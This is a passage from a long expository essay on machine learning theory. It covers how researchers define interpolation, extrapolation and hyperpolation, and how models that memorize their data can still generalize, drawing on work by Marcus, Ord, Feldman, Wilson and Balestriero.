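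*x* = *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*x*ₙ, where no weight *α* is negative and the weights add up to 1

In the stone example, 2.5 is inside the hull because it is the average of 2 and 3, while 8 is outside because no weighted average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equals 8. For points on a flat page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Others use the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs the distribution can produce. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of neural networks that write programs, defines its "interpolation regime" by the support of the training data. The support can have gaps that the hull covers. If the training times come from two ranges, 1 to 2 seconds and 3 to 4 seconds, then 2.5 is inside the hull but outside the support. The support can also extend beyond the hull. If the times can come from anywhere between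 1 and 5 seconds but the latest in the sample is 4, then 4.5 is inside the support but outside the hull.

A third definition assumes that natural data lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Ord's example is the position of every mobile phone in the world. Plotted in three dimensions, the positions form a two-dimensional surface, that of the Earth. Their convex hull includes the Earth's interior, so a phone at the centre of the planet would count as interpolation. Yet if the Earth were a perfect sphere, a new phone in a street would be outside the hull of all the existing ones, even though it lies between two of them along the surface, because the surface curves outwards.

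Freeborn thinks that most predictions by deep networks resemble the phone in the street, in that they fall outside the convex hull but are close to interpolation along the manifold. Balestriero and colleagues argue that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They therefore question whether the hull definition is a good guide to how well a model will generalize. Ord points out a difficulty with the manifold definition too. A closed line on a sphere divides the sphere into two finite parts, and it isn't obvious which is the inside.

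*Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, defines interpolation without geometry. It says a model is interpolating when the training data represent the system well enough for accurate results, and adds that one can judge this only after applying the model. Anything the model gets right therefore counts as being in the "domain of interpolation". This definition makes it trivially true that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly, so no model could provide a counterexample. The review calls success on unseen systems "generalization" instead.

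### Marcus's even numbers

A well-known experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus shows how much can depend on these choices. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a small network to return whatever number it received (the identity function). The network had ten input units, ten output units and ten units in between. Each input was a whole number from 0 to 1,023 in binary, with one unit for each digit. The network mastered the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers, but failed on odd numbers when trained only on even ones. For example, given 1,023 (ten 1s), it returned 1,022 (nine 1s and a 0). Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of units or layers didn't help. Adults who saw a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

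The failure follows from the rule that adjusts the connections between units. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*,

change in strength = learning rate × error signal at *j* × activation of *a*

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was never active in training and its connections never changed. The last output unit's target was always 0, so it learned to give 0. Its error signal depended only on its own target, so nothing the network learned about copying the other nine digits carried over to the tenth. Marcus stressed that the result was a reasonable inference from the training data, though not the one people make.

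Freeborn, citing a later paper by Marcus, writes that the network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical results for odd numbers, which lay outside its training set. On the number line, 7 is clearly a case of interpolation because it lies between 6 and 8. But the network received numbers as binary digits. In the last four digits, 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. Any weighted average of even numbers in this form has 0 in the last place, while 7 has 1, so 7 is outside their convex hull in the space of digits.

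The encoding also determines whether the network succeeds. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) considers a network with one input unit, which holds the entire number, and one output unit. If the connection between them has strength 1, the network copies every number, odd or even, and it can learn to do this from a handful of examples. It would return 7 for 7 and 1,023 for 1,023, though 1,023 is larger than any even number in the training set. That is successful extrapolation on the number line but weak evidence of understanding, because the design left the network almost nothing to learn except what to multiply by.

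Marcus defined an input as within the "training space" if each of its features took the same value somewhere in the training data. He suggested thinking of generalization within this space as interpolation and beyond it as extrapolation. The space can be larger than the convex hull of the training data. If the training inputs are 101 and 011, then 111 is in the training space because each position is 1 in at least one of them. But 111 isn't a weighted average of the two, so it counts as interpolation under Marcus's definition and extrapolation under the one used by Balestriero and colleagues.

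Twenty-two years later, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defined "interpolation" and "extrapolation" by the convex hull. In a footnote, its authors wrote that they were surprised to find no existing definition in the machine learning literature. Marcus's definition had appeared in a psychology journal. They had found earlier papers that used the words in the hull sense, and another that used "extrapolation" for strong generalization in general.

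### Marcus and Elman

Marcus claimed that such networks "cannot generalize outside the training space." Jeff Elman, whose language network was one of Marcus's targets, replied the same year that the claim was ambiguous (*Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, 1998). He took the usual meaning to be giving the right output for an input that wasn't in the training data. He thought Marcus's meaning required handling inputs with an entirely new kind of feature. Elman saw nothing wrong with failing at that, since people can't see infrared light either.

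Elman then showed that a network could succeed in the usual sense. He trained it to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences from an artificial language, none of which used "boy" as a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it treated "boy" as a possible continuation, because the word had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob".

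Marcus replied that Elman had "obscured the issues". The unit for "boy" had been active in training, so the new sentence was inside the training space, and Marcus had never denied that networks could generalize there. His claim was about functions like identity, in which every new input needs a new output. Elman's success is therefore compatible with the failure Marcus reported.

They did disagree about whether the failure matters, and Marcus had a better answer than Elman allowed. In another experiment in the 1998 paper, he first trained the network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, so that the last unit was no longer new to it. He then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only, and it still couldn't reverse odd ones. People who learned to reverse strings of digits would hardly need separate lessons for each position. But the result concerns small networks of the 1990s with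 a particular encoding and training rule, so it doesn't establish a limit on neural networks in general.

### Longer and later

Marcus also mentioned networks that read words aloud and have a separate set of units for each syllable. A word with more syllables than any training word lies outside such a network's training space, so reading it correctly would be extrapolation. Many researchers would now call that success "length generalization", a term in the title of a February 2026 paper by Tong, Cakar and Pehlevan on the publication list of the Kempner Institute (2026), a research centre at Harvard.

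In the study of time series, extrapolation means predicting later values from earlier ones. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* traces this tradition to the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener. In the 1940s they worked out how to do this for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Wiener's practical problem was to predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived.

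A stationary series has the same distribution in the future as in the past, so extrapolation in Wiener's sense can be entirely in-distribution. Next week's tides, for example, haven't happened yet, but their heights will probably be similar to those of past tides. A language model extrapolates in this sense every time it produces a word, whether or not it can handle an unfamiliar problem.

### Hyperpolation

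Ord argues that interpolation and extrapolation leave out a third case, which he calls hyperpolation, where the question lies in a direction in which the data never varied. If gravity is treated as a second input in the falling-stone example, the measurements all lie along a single line in the plane of time and gravity, because they were all made on Earth. Answering a question about 8 seconds on Earth means extrapolating further along that line. A question about the Moon requires hyperpolation, because the Moon's different gravity puts it off the line.

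His formal definition uses the affine hull, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For points along a line, it is the whole infinite line. A new input is interpolation if it is in the convex hull, extrapolation if it is only in the affine hull, and hyperpolation if it is in neither. By this definition, Marcus's odd numbers in binary are hyperpolation, since every weighted sum of the training inputs has 0 as its last digit.

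Ord uses the curve cos(√(*x*² + 400)) to show how one can infer something about a direction in which there are no data. The 400 looks arbitrary, but replacing it with *y*² gives cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)), a pattern of circular ripples. The original curve is a straight cut through the ripples 20 units from the centre. The full pattern is simpler than the cut, so a preference for simple explanations leads from the cut to the ripples. In an online discussion of Ord's paper, a reader objected that this works only for slices of something simpler, whereas people can interpolate between any set of points. Someone pointed out in reply that one can always copy the known values into the new dimension, though this is dull. Ord conjectures that slices of something simpler may be the only cases with a best answer other than copying.

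In 2024 Ord suggested that a limited ability to hyperpolate was holding back the creativity of AI systems. One of his reasons was that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. AI systems have since proved new theorems, so that reason is out of date. It is hard to say whether they hyperpolated in doing so, because mathematical ideas have no given coordinates.

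Even where there are coordinates, whether a model interpolates, extrapolates or hyperpolates depends on what its output is compared with. Ord notes that some models turn a photograph into a short film. Relative to the photograph, which is a single moment, this is hyperpolation into time. But these models trained on films, and Ord presumes that they learn to do it mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from those.

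### Definitions still in conflict

Researchers were still using "extrapolation" in different ways in 2026. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat it as prediction for any sequence of words that did not occur in training. They observe that a prompt almost never matches a training prompt exactly, so nearly everything a language model does is extrapolation. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses the word for inputs that are unlike the training set or outside it, and describes the model as "basically guessing" on them, with failure "almost guaranteed". A reader who combined Cen and Zhu's definition with Valdenegro-Toro's claim about failure would conclude that language models almost always fail.

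*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) is as pessimistic as the lecture notes, and concludes that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data". Its argument starts from a theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network matches the function as closely as one likes. But the theorem doesn't cover what happens outside the region, so it doesn't show that the network must fail there. The region can also be much larger than the one the training data cover. Marcus had already pointed out that theorems of this kind concern what some network can represent, not what a network will learn.

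In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) ask for which functions stable extrapolation is possible, and how far beyond the training region. This is more useful than asking whether networks can extrapolate, because the answer can depend on the function and the distance.

### What each sense would imply

| Word | Sense | What it would imply about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Exact fitting | Nothing alone; a stored table and a correct formula can both do it |
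| | Word-for-word output | The model has stored that passage; the rest is open |
| | High leave-one-out score | The answer to that example depended on having seen it |
| | Success that depends on accidents of the sample | Counts against understanding |
| Generalization | Small gap between training and test error | Nothing alone; a constant answer has almost no gap |
| | Success on new examples from the training distribution | Counts against a stored table, but not against a shortcut |
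| | Success on a different distribution | Counts against any shortcut that the change breaks |
| Interpolation | Exact fitting | As for memorization |
| | New input inside the hull or support, or along the manifold | Success may need only a good local fit |
| | Whatever the model gets right | Nothing; true by definition |
| Extrapolation | Outside the convex hull | Little alone; the input may still be close to familiar ones |
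| | Outside the support or off the manifold | Success suggests structure beyond a local fit, unless the design supplied it |
| | Longer than any training sequence | Success suggests a procedure that the model can repeat |
| | Later in time | Little, if conditions are the same as before |
| Hyperpolation | Outside the affine hull | Success suggests a simpler structure behind the data, or knowledge from elsewhere |

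## Learning theory: whether a model that memorizes can also generalize

Statisticians long expected a model that fits noisy data exactly to predict new data poorly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook statement that such fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all." Yet large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Theorists have since worked out several ways this can happen.

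### The classical argument

Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs "boat" or "lorry" by tossing a coin. A model flexible enough to fit any set of labels will fit these perfectly, but no model can predict coin tosses, so it will be wrong about half the time on new photographs labelled the same way. If the same model fits 1,000 correct labels, its perfect score is no evidence that it will do well on new photographs, because it would have fit random labels just as well. But if a model can produce only a few of the possible labellings and one of them matches the correct labels, the model has probably found a pattern that also holds for new photographs.

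The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility for a class of functions, such as all those that a network can compute with different parameter values. It is the largest number *d* such that the class can label some set of *d* inputs in all 2*ᵈ* possible ways. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a page, and each function draws a straight line and labels everything on one side a boat. If three points form a triangle, each of the eight possible labellings can be produced by some line. For any four points, at least one of the sixteen labellings is impossible, so the VC dimension is 3.

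Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, review the guarantee that follows. With high probability, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + *C*√(*d*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *C* is a constant. The test examples must come from the training distribution, but the guarantee holds whatever that distribution is. Set *C* to 1 for illustration. With 10,000 training points, the last term for the straight lines is √(3/10,000), or 0.017, so a line that does well on the training points will do almost as well on new ones.

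For networks that compute surfaces made of flat pieces, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters, times the number of layers, times the logarithm of the number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives upper and lower limits of about this size. A network with a million parameters and ten layers therefore has a VC dimension of about 100 million. With 50,000 training images, √(*d*/*n*) is about 45, which limits the error rate on new images to 4,500 per cent. This guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would take ten billion training images. Even if the VC dimension were a hundred times smaller, the limit with 50,000 images would be 450 per cent.

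A better proof can't restore the guarantee without further assumptions, because for any method of choosing a function from the class, there is some distribution on which the error exceeds the lowest in the class by an amount that also grows with √(*d*/*n*). But photographs of boats and lorries may not resemble that distribution, so a flexible model can predict very well without a guarantee. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that the networks that fitted random labels on ImageNet don't contradict the VC bounds. They only show that the bounds are looser than they could be.

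Long before deep learning, statisticians had an example of a model that memorizes its training data and still generalizes. The nearest-neighbour method stores every training example and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It can fit any labels, yet Cover and Hart proved in the 1960s that, with enough data and under some smoothness assumptions, its error is at most twice the lowest possible. In *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*, Shalizi cites this result as a reason the behaviour of neural networks should have been less surprising.

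### Spikes that do little harm

Suppose someone measures how far a stone has fallen at 30 random moments between 1 and 4 seconds, and each measurement has a random error with variance *σ*². A function could follow the correct formula except for a narrow triangular spike at each of the 30 times, just tall enough to reach the measured distance. It would fit every measurement exactly, errors included. If each spike is 0.002 seconds wide, the spikes cover 2 per cent of the range, so at a random new time the function nearly always gives the same answer as the formula. On average, the spikes add about 0.007*σ*² to the squared error.

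Joining the 30 measurements with straight lines also fits them exactly, but the errors at the two ends of each line affect the whole line. This adds about 0.67*σ*² on average, a hundred times as much, and more measurements don't reduce it. If someone repeats the measurements at the same times, both functions have the expected squared error of 2*σ*² that Shalizi calculated for every exact fit. They differ only at new times. Shalizi notes that a calculation with fixed inputs can't distinguish good exact fits from bad ones.

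Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. The spikes have to get narrower as the data accumulate, because 1,500 of them at the present width would add up to the whole range. The example is also easier than real learning because it starts from the correct formula. A real learner has to find the smooth part from the same noisy data, and the theorems describe when one procedure can both do that and fit the data exactly.

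In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) show that the spikes are essential when the number of input variables is fixed. They study kernel regression, which builds its predictions out of bumps centred on the training points, and very wide networks, which behave similarly. If a function fits part of the noise and isn't much spikier than the smoothest function that fits all the data, its error stays above the lowest possible by a fixed amount, however much data it gets. Infinitely wide standard networks have this problem. The researchers fixed it by adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to the function that each unit applies to its input. They trained both kinds of network on 15 noisy points on a circle. The standard network fitted the points too smoothly and predicted badly, while the modified one fitted them with sharp spikes and predicted nearly as well as possible. When they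 put the modified network's parameters into a standard one, the spikes disappeared and the smooth curve remained.

With many inputs, noise can hide without visible spikes. Bartlett and colleagues analyse linear regression with more parameters than examples. Infinitely many parameter settings then fit the data exactly, and the method they study picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in *k* directions and slightly, by equal amounts, in *m* others. Leaving out constants, fitting the noise adds

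*σ*²(*k*/*n* + *n*/*m*)

to the expected squared error. With 100 examples, 5 strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, this is 0.06*σ*². With only 500 weak directions it is 0.25*σ*². The method spreads the noise thinly over the weak directions, and new inputs have so little in each of them that the predictions hardly change. So the number of weak directions must be much larger than the number of examples, and their total variance must also be small, or the method will spread the signal over them as well.

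These conditions concern the data as much as the model. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that, for methods that minimize something other than the sum of squares, whether overfitting is benign can depend even on whether the data are Gaussian. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conjecture that trained deep networks also consist of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise, but the proofs they review are for simpler models.

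Even so, the stone example refutes the common inference that a model that has memorized noise must lack the rule. The function with the spikes contains both the correct formula and 30 stored errors. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that language models may be overfitting in this local way when they give the stock answer to an altered brainteaser. If so, they would make mistakes on problems close to the familiar puzzle but not on most others.

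### When storing single cases helps

Benign overfitting does little harm to accuracy but doesn't improve it. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman argues that the best accuracy requires some memorization. Most categories have subtypes, many of them rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings, and even a large training set will contain some combinations only once.

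Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of boats and lorries, and 200 of them are the only examples of their subtypes. A hundred of these come from unusual subtypes, each of which accounts for one photograph in 1,000. The other hundred come from a vast number of extremely rare subtypes, each of which accounts for one in a million. Suppose also that the learner can't work out the label of one subtype from the others. Unless it has stored an example of a subtype, it has to guess the label, with an even chance of being right.

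Storing the label of one unusual photograph replaces a guess with the right answer on 0.1 per cent of new photographs, which raises expected accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. A hundred such labels raise it by 5 points, while the hundred freak labels together raise it by only 0.005 points. Because each subtype appears exactly once in the training data, the learner has no way to separate the useful labels from the freak ones, and must store all 200 to gain the 5 points.

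Feldman's theorem generalizes this calculation. In its simplest form, it states that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* × expected number of single cases the model gets wrong

where *τ* is the average frequency of a subtype, given that it has turned up once in the training data. In the example *τ* is about 0.0005. A learner that stores none of the 200 labels gets about 100 of them wrong, and the product is the same 5 points. Feldman also works out a case in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, as is roughly true of words in a language. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are single cases. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit the single cases has an error about 7 points above the lowest possible, which is about 15 per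 cent.

A model can even benefit from storing mistakes. If one in ten of the single-case labels is wrong, storing all of them still gains 4 points, since each is much more likely to be right than wrong. But if a photograph with a wrong label belongs to a subtype with dozens of correct examples, the model can learn the right answer from those, and storing the mistake may do harm. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) extends Feldman's argument to problems in which an accurate model has to retain details irrelevant to its task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, points out that it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble ordinary datasets.

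Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found direct evidence for the basic effect. They looked for pairs of similar, unusual images with one in the training set and the other in the test set, and found many in which removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the matching test image. Feldman also cites results from private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. On photographs of house numbers, the same model reached 82.7 per cent accuracy with private training and 92.8 per cent with ordinary training. This evidence is weaker because private training usually adds random noise, which can reduce accuracy for other reasons.

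The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the learner can't infer the label of a rare subtype from the common ones. A model that has the shape rule can label a boat on a trailer without storing that example. But nobody can deduce that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so storing an answer is a sign of poor understanding only if a rule would have given it.

### Whether existing theory explains deep learning

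In 2016 Zhang and colleagues argued from the random-label experiments that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization. Five years later, in an extended version of the paper, they argued that it still did. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that "it never did," because decades-old theories already explain the results.

Wilson's main idea is to let a model fit anything but make it prefer simple fits, which he calls a soft inductive bias. He illustrates it with a polynomial that includes powers of *x* up to 150, with a penalty that grows steeply with the power. On data with a simple structure the polynomial gives a sensible curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A bound from the 1980s makes the idea precise. Before seeing any data, choose a code that gives each possible function a description in bits. With 95 per cent probability,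 every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

where *K* is the length of its description. The bound depends on how simple the chosen function is, and the other functions that the model could have computed don't matter.

The boats and lorries from the discussion of compression show what this achieves. With 1,000 training photographs and the same invented lengths, the bound gives these limits:

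| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Training error | Limit on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table of labels | 1,000 | 0% | 59% |
| Shape rule | 300 | 0% | 32% |
| Water rule | 50 | 2% | 16% |

The bound's limit for the stored table is worse than guessing, so it provides no useful guarantee for memorization. But the bound provides its best guarantee for the water rule, which is a shortcut, so even a very tight bound of this kind can't show that a model understands what it is classifying.

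A network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to describe. With 50,000 images, the limit is then about 1,500 per cent, so it is useful only if the network can be compressed. Trained networks can be much simpler than their parameter counts suggest. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6 per cent error for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee comes from a related method called PAC-Bayes, which can save bits by describing a whole set of good networks rather than one in particular.

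Someone could accept these bounds but doubt that they explain much, because they apply to a network that training has already made compressible. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions a recent paper whose compression bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones generalize better in practice. Wilson points to newer bounds that get tighter as networks grow, but concedes that it is still not known why larger networks are more compressible.

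Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that networks tend to learn simple functions, and cite Wilson. But they think nobody has explained how this tendency arises, or which measure of complexity, if any, networks minimize. They expect the answer to come from studying the training process. Wilson doubts that the details of training matter so much. He cites an experiment in which researchers tried random parameter values until some fitted the data, and these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This suggests that most parameter settings that fit the data also generalize. But guessing is feasible only on small problems, so the experiment provides limited evidence about large networks.

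Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, explain generalization through the training process. They separate the directions in which training changes a network's outputs from those in which it doesn't, and prove that noise in the unchanged directions has no effect on any test prediction. Some noise does get into the directions that change, but it builds up slowly because random pushes mostly cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, equal pushes in the same direction move a network 10,000 units, while pushes that are randomly forwards or backwards typically move it about 100. Their central formula uses the path that training took, so it is better at explaining why a particular run generalized than at predicting whether one will.

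Wilson is right that the success of deep learning doesn't refute the older theory. Shalizi found it "very weird" that models able to memorize their data could generalize. He also thinks this contradicts nothing that learning theorists have proved, but he is still uneasy about how the parts fit together. His view seems the better summary, because a theory that takes compressibility as given doesn't explain why networks trained on real data are compressible. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the current state of the theory "plural rather than unified by a single theorem."

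### Equal test scores, different rules

All these guarantees are for new examples from the training distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even perfect performance on such examples leaves much of a language model's behaviour undetermined. Their example is an artificial language whose strings, such as ab and aaabbb, are all those that obey both a counting rule (as many a's as b's) and an order rule (no a comes after a b).

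The prompt "abaa" already breaks the order rule, but a model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding two b's. Another model might add one b and stop. The test loss can't distinguish them, because it measures how much probability a model gives to the test strings, and no string in the language begins with "abaa". The two models could give the same probability to every string in the language and have the same, lowest possible test loss. More data from the same source wouldn't help, because none of it would contain the prompt. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when even unlimited data can't determine it.

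The researchers trained a transformer on this language and gave it prompts of eight letters that broke the order rule. Averaged over 20 training runs, it still obeyed the counting rule in 43.7 per cent of its completions, which they call rule extrapolation. An untrained network scored zero, but that is a low bar, and the trained network failed more often than not. The more important result came from two other models, which had extra training that either encouraged or discouraged the counting rule on such prompts. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of rule extrapolation were very different. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that the 43.7 per cent must come from preferences built into the network and its training, because the test loss does not reward rule extrapolation.

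In a real language, hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose one prompt in a million is of an odd kind with two possible continuations, whose correct probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent. A model that swaps these probabilities but is otherwise perfect has an average loss only about 0.000002 higher, in units where the loss for predicting a fair coin toss is 0.69. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Under the assumptions of an earlier theory of how this ability arises, they take a model that has it and construct another that lacks it. The two models' test losses can be made as close as one likes, provided the prompts are long enough.

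Evidence that a model generalizes therefore need not show whether it can extrapolate. To prove anything about the falling stone at 8 seconds, a theorist has to add an assumption about the function or about which functions the learner tends to select, and measurements from 1 to 4 seconds can't confirm that the assumption holds outside that range.

One example is enough to prove that a model can store noise and still learn the right rule, or that two models with equal scores can follow different rules. But such a proof doesn't show which of the two models a developer has trained. To find out, someone has to try prompts like "abaa" or look inside the network.

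## Geometry: whether new inputs lie inside the training data

The prompt "abaa" was outside the training distribution because it broke a rule that every training string obeyed. Photographs obey no such rule, so anyone who says that image classifiers only interpolate needs another way to tell whether a new photograph lies inside the training data. Balestriero and colleagues used the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, and found that new photographs almost never lie inside it. They concluded that models already in use extrapolate. They saw no reason to avoid extrapolation or treat it as a sign of poor generalization, since some of these models outperform humans.

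### How many examples fill a hull

Part of their case is a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions, which they credit to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi (1988). As they state it, a new point tends to fall inside the hull of *N* earlier ones only if

*N* > 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> / *d*

This comes to about 1,100 examples for 30 dimensions and about 10<sup>13</sup> for 100. The theorem describes what happens as *d* grows without limit, so these are only rough estimates of the number needed.

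Balestriero and colleagues' threshold is far too low, even as a rough estimate. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out when the hull of random points fills most of the ball, and so when a new point will probably fall inside the hull. Their threshold is about *d*<sup>(*d*+1)/2</sup>, or 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> examples for 30 dimensions and 10<sup>101</sup> for 100. The smaller number is how many points one can draw before at least one of them is likely to lie inside the hull of the others. Similarly, a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing some pair who share a birthday, but you would have to meet 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. The error doesn't undermine Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion, because the correct threshold makes interpolation even rarer than they said.

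The effect also occurs for shapes other than a ball. In *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) proved that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the dimension for a broad family of distributions on convex shapes. For Gaussian data, where each feature follows a bell curve, Bonnet and colleagues give a threshold of about *e*<sup>*d*/2</sup>, which is 3.3 million examples for 30 dimensions and 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> for 100.

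In high dimensions, a new point nearly always falls outside the hull because it lies farther out in some direction than every training example. A point inside the hull is a weighted average of the examples. If the examples are projected onto the line from the centre of the data through that point, its position on the line is the same weighted average of their positions, so at least one example must lie as far out as the point does. In 30 dimensions, a typical Gaussian point is √30, or about 5.5, standard deviations from the centre. An example lies that far out in one particular direction only about once in 46 million draws, so a million examples will usually include none.

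Measurements by Balestriero and colleagues follow this pattern. The researchers took a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, that turns each photograph into 512 numbers, or features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the features at random and checked how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images.

| Features used | Typical distance from the centre, if Gaussian | Examples in a million that lie further out in that direction, if Gaussian | Test images inside the hull, as measured |
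|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 standard deviations | about 780 | 90% |
| 20 | 4.5 | about 4 | 26% |
| 30 | 5.5 | 0.02 | 1% |

Training the network didn't bring the test images inside the hull. With random parameters, the same network placed 91, 30 and 3 per cent of them inside. The researchers also tried raw pixels, and the share inside the hull fell exponentially as they used more pixels.

The number of training examples needed for new inputs to lie inside the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. The data manifold can have far fewer dimensions than there are pixels without reducing that number. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data on a single winding curve. The curve has only one dimension, but this didn't help, because a curve can bend through any number of dimensions. When they instead put the data in a flat four-dimensional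 space, they could add as many surrounding dimensions as they liked without needing more examples.

Two-dimensional plots can hide whether a point lies outside the hull of the others. The researchers took all the corners of a cube in 8 or more dimensions, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular plotting methods. In the plots, many corners falsely appeared to lie among the rest.

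A year earlier, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, had defended the hull as a useful guide. They studied 109 classification datasets and concluded that points outside the hull are usually harder to classify. But some of their datasets had as few as two features, and with so few, a hull can enclose much of the space. They accepted that the hull is useless once features outnumber examples, because it is then too flat for a new point to fall inside. They also noted that a point just outside the hull but near known examples may be easier to classify than one inside it where examples are sparse.

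### Paths along the manifold

François Chollet, an AI researcher and textbook author, thinks we should look for interpolation on the manifold rather than in the hull. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, which doesn't look like a photograph of anything. But one handwritten 4 can change smoothly into another through a series of legible 4s. This path stays on the manifold, unlike the straight line of pixel averages between the two images. As Freeborn explains Chollet's view, a deep network learns to unfold the manifold until simple interpolation works.

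*Fundamentals of machine learning*, Manning's summary of a chapter from the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, says that networks generalize because they can interpolate between the points they have seen, so their training data must cover the data manifold densely. The textbook describes deep learning models as big curves fitted to large datasets and says they adapt poorly to novelty.

This reply is hard to test because researchers must estimate coordinates along the manifold before they can check whether a new image lies between old ones. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, attempted this for small networks that classified handwritten digits or the photographs in CIFAR-10. The last layer before each network's output had 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the activity of those units into 2, 4,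 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuilt the activity from them. If the classifier worked as well on the rebuilt activity as on the original, the compressed numbers must have kept the information it used. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four were. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer. In these small spaces, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

An example with two units shows how the same input can be inside one hull and outside another. Suppose one number, *x*, fully describes an image, and the units respond to it with the bell-shaped curves *e*<sup>−*x*²</sup> and *e*<sup>−(*x*−1)²</sup>. The training images are at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the test image is at *x* = 0.5.

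| | *x* | First unit | Second unit | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| Training image | 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Test image | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.56 |

On the scale of *x*, the test image is halfway between the training images. But it is outside their hull in the space of the units, because every weighted average of the two training rows sums to 1.37 and the test image's row sums to 1.56. Balestriero and colleagues measured hulls in spaces like that of the units, while Chollet has something like *x* in mind. Their claims about where new images lie are therefore compatible, and Freeborn thinks both are probably right.

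Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that most test images are inside the hull is less impressive than it sounds. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and eight Gaussian features, over a hundred training examples would lie farther out than a typical new point in that point's direction, so most new points would be inside the hull whether or not the classifier was any good. For a given number of dimensions, a network's accuracy had no obvious link to the share of test images inside the hull.

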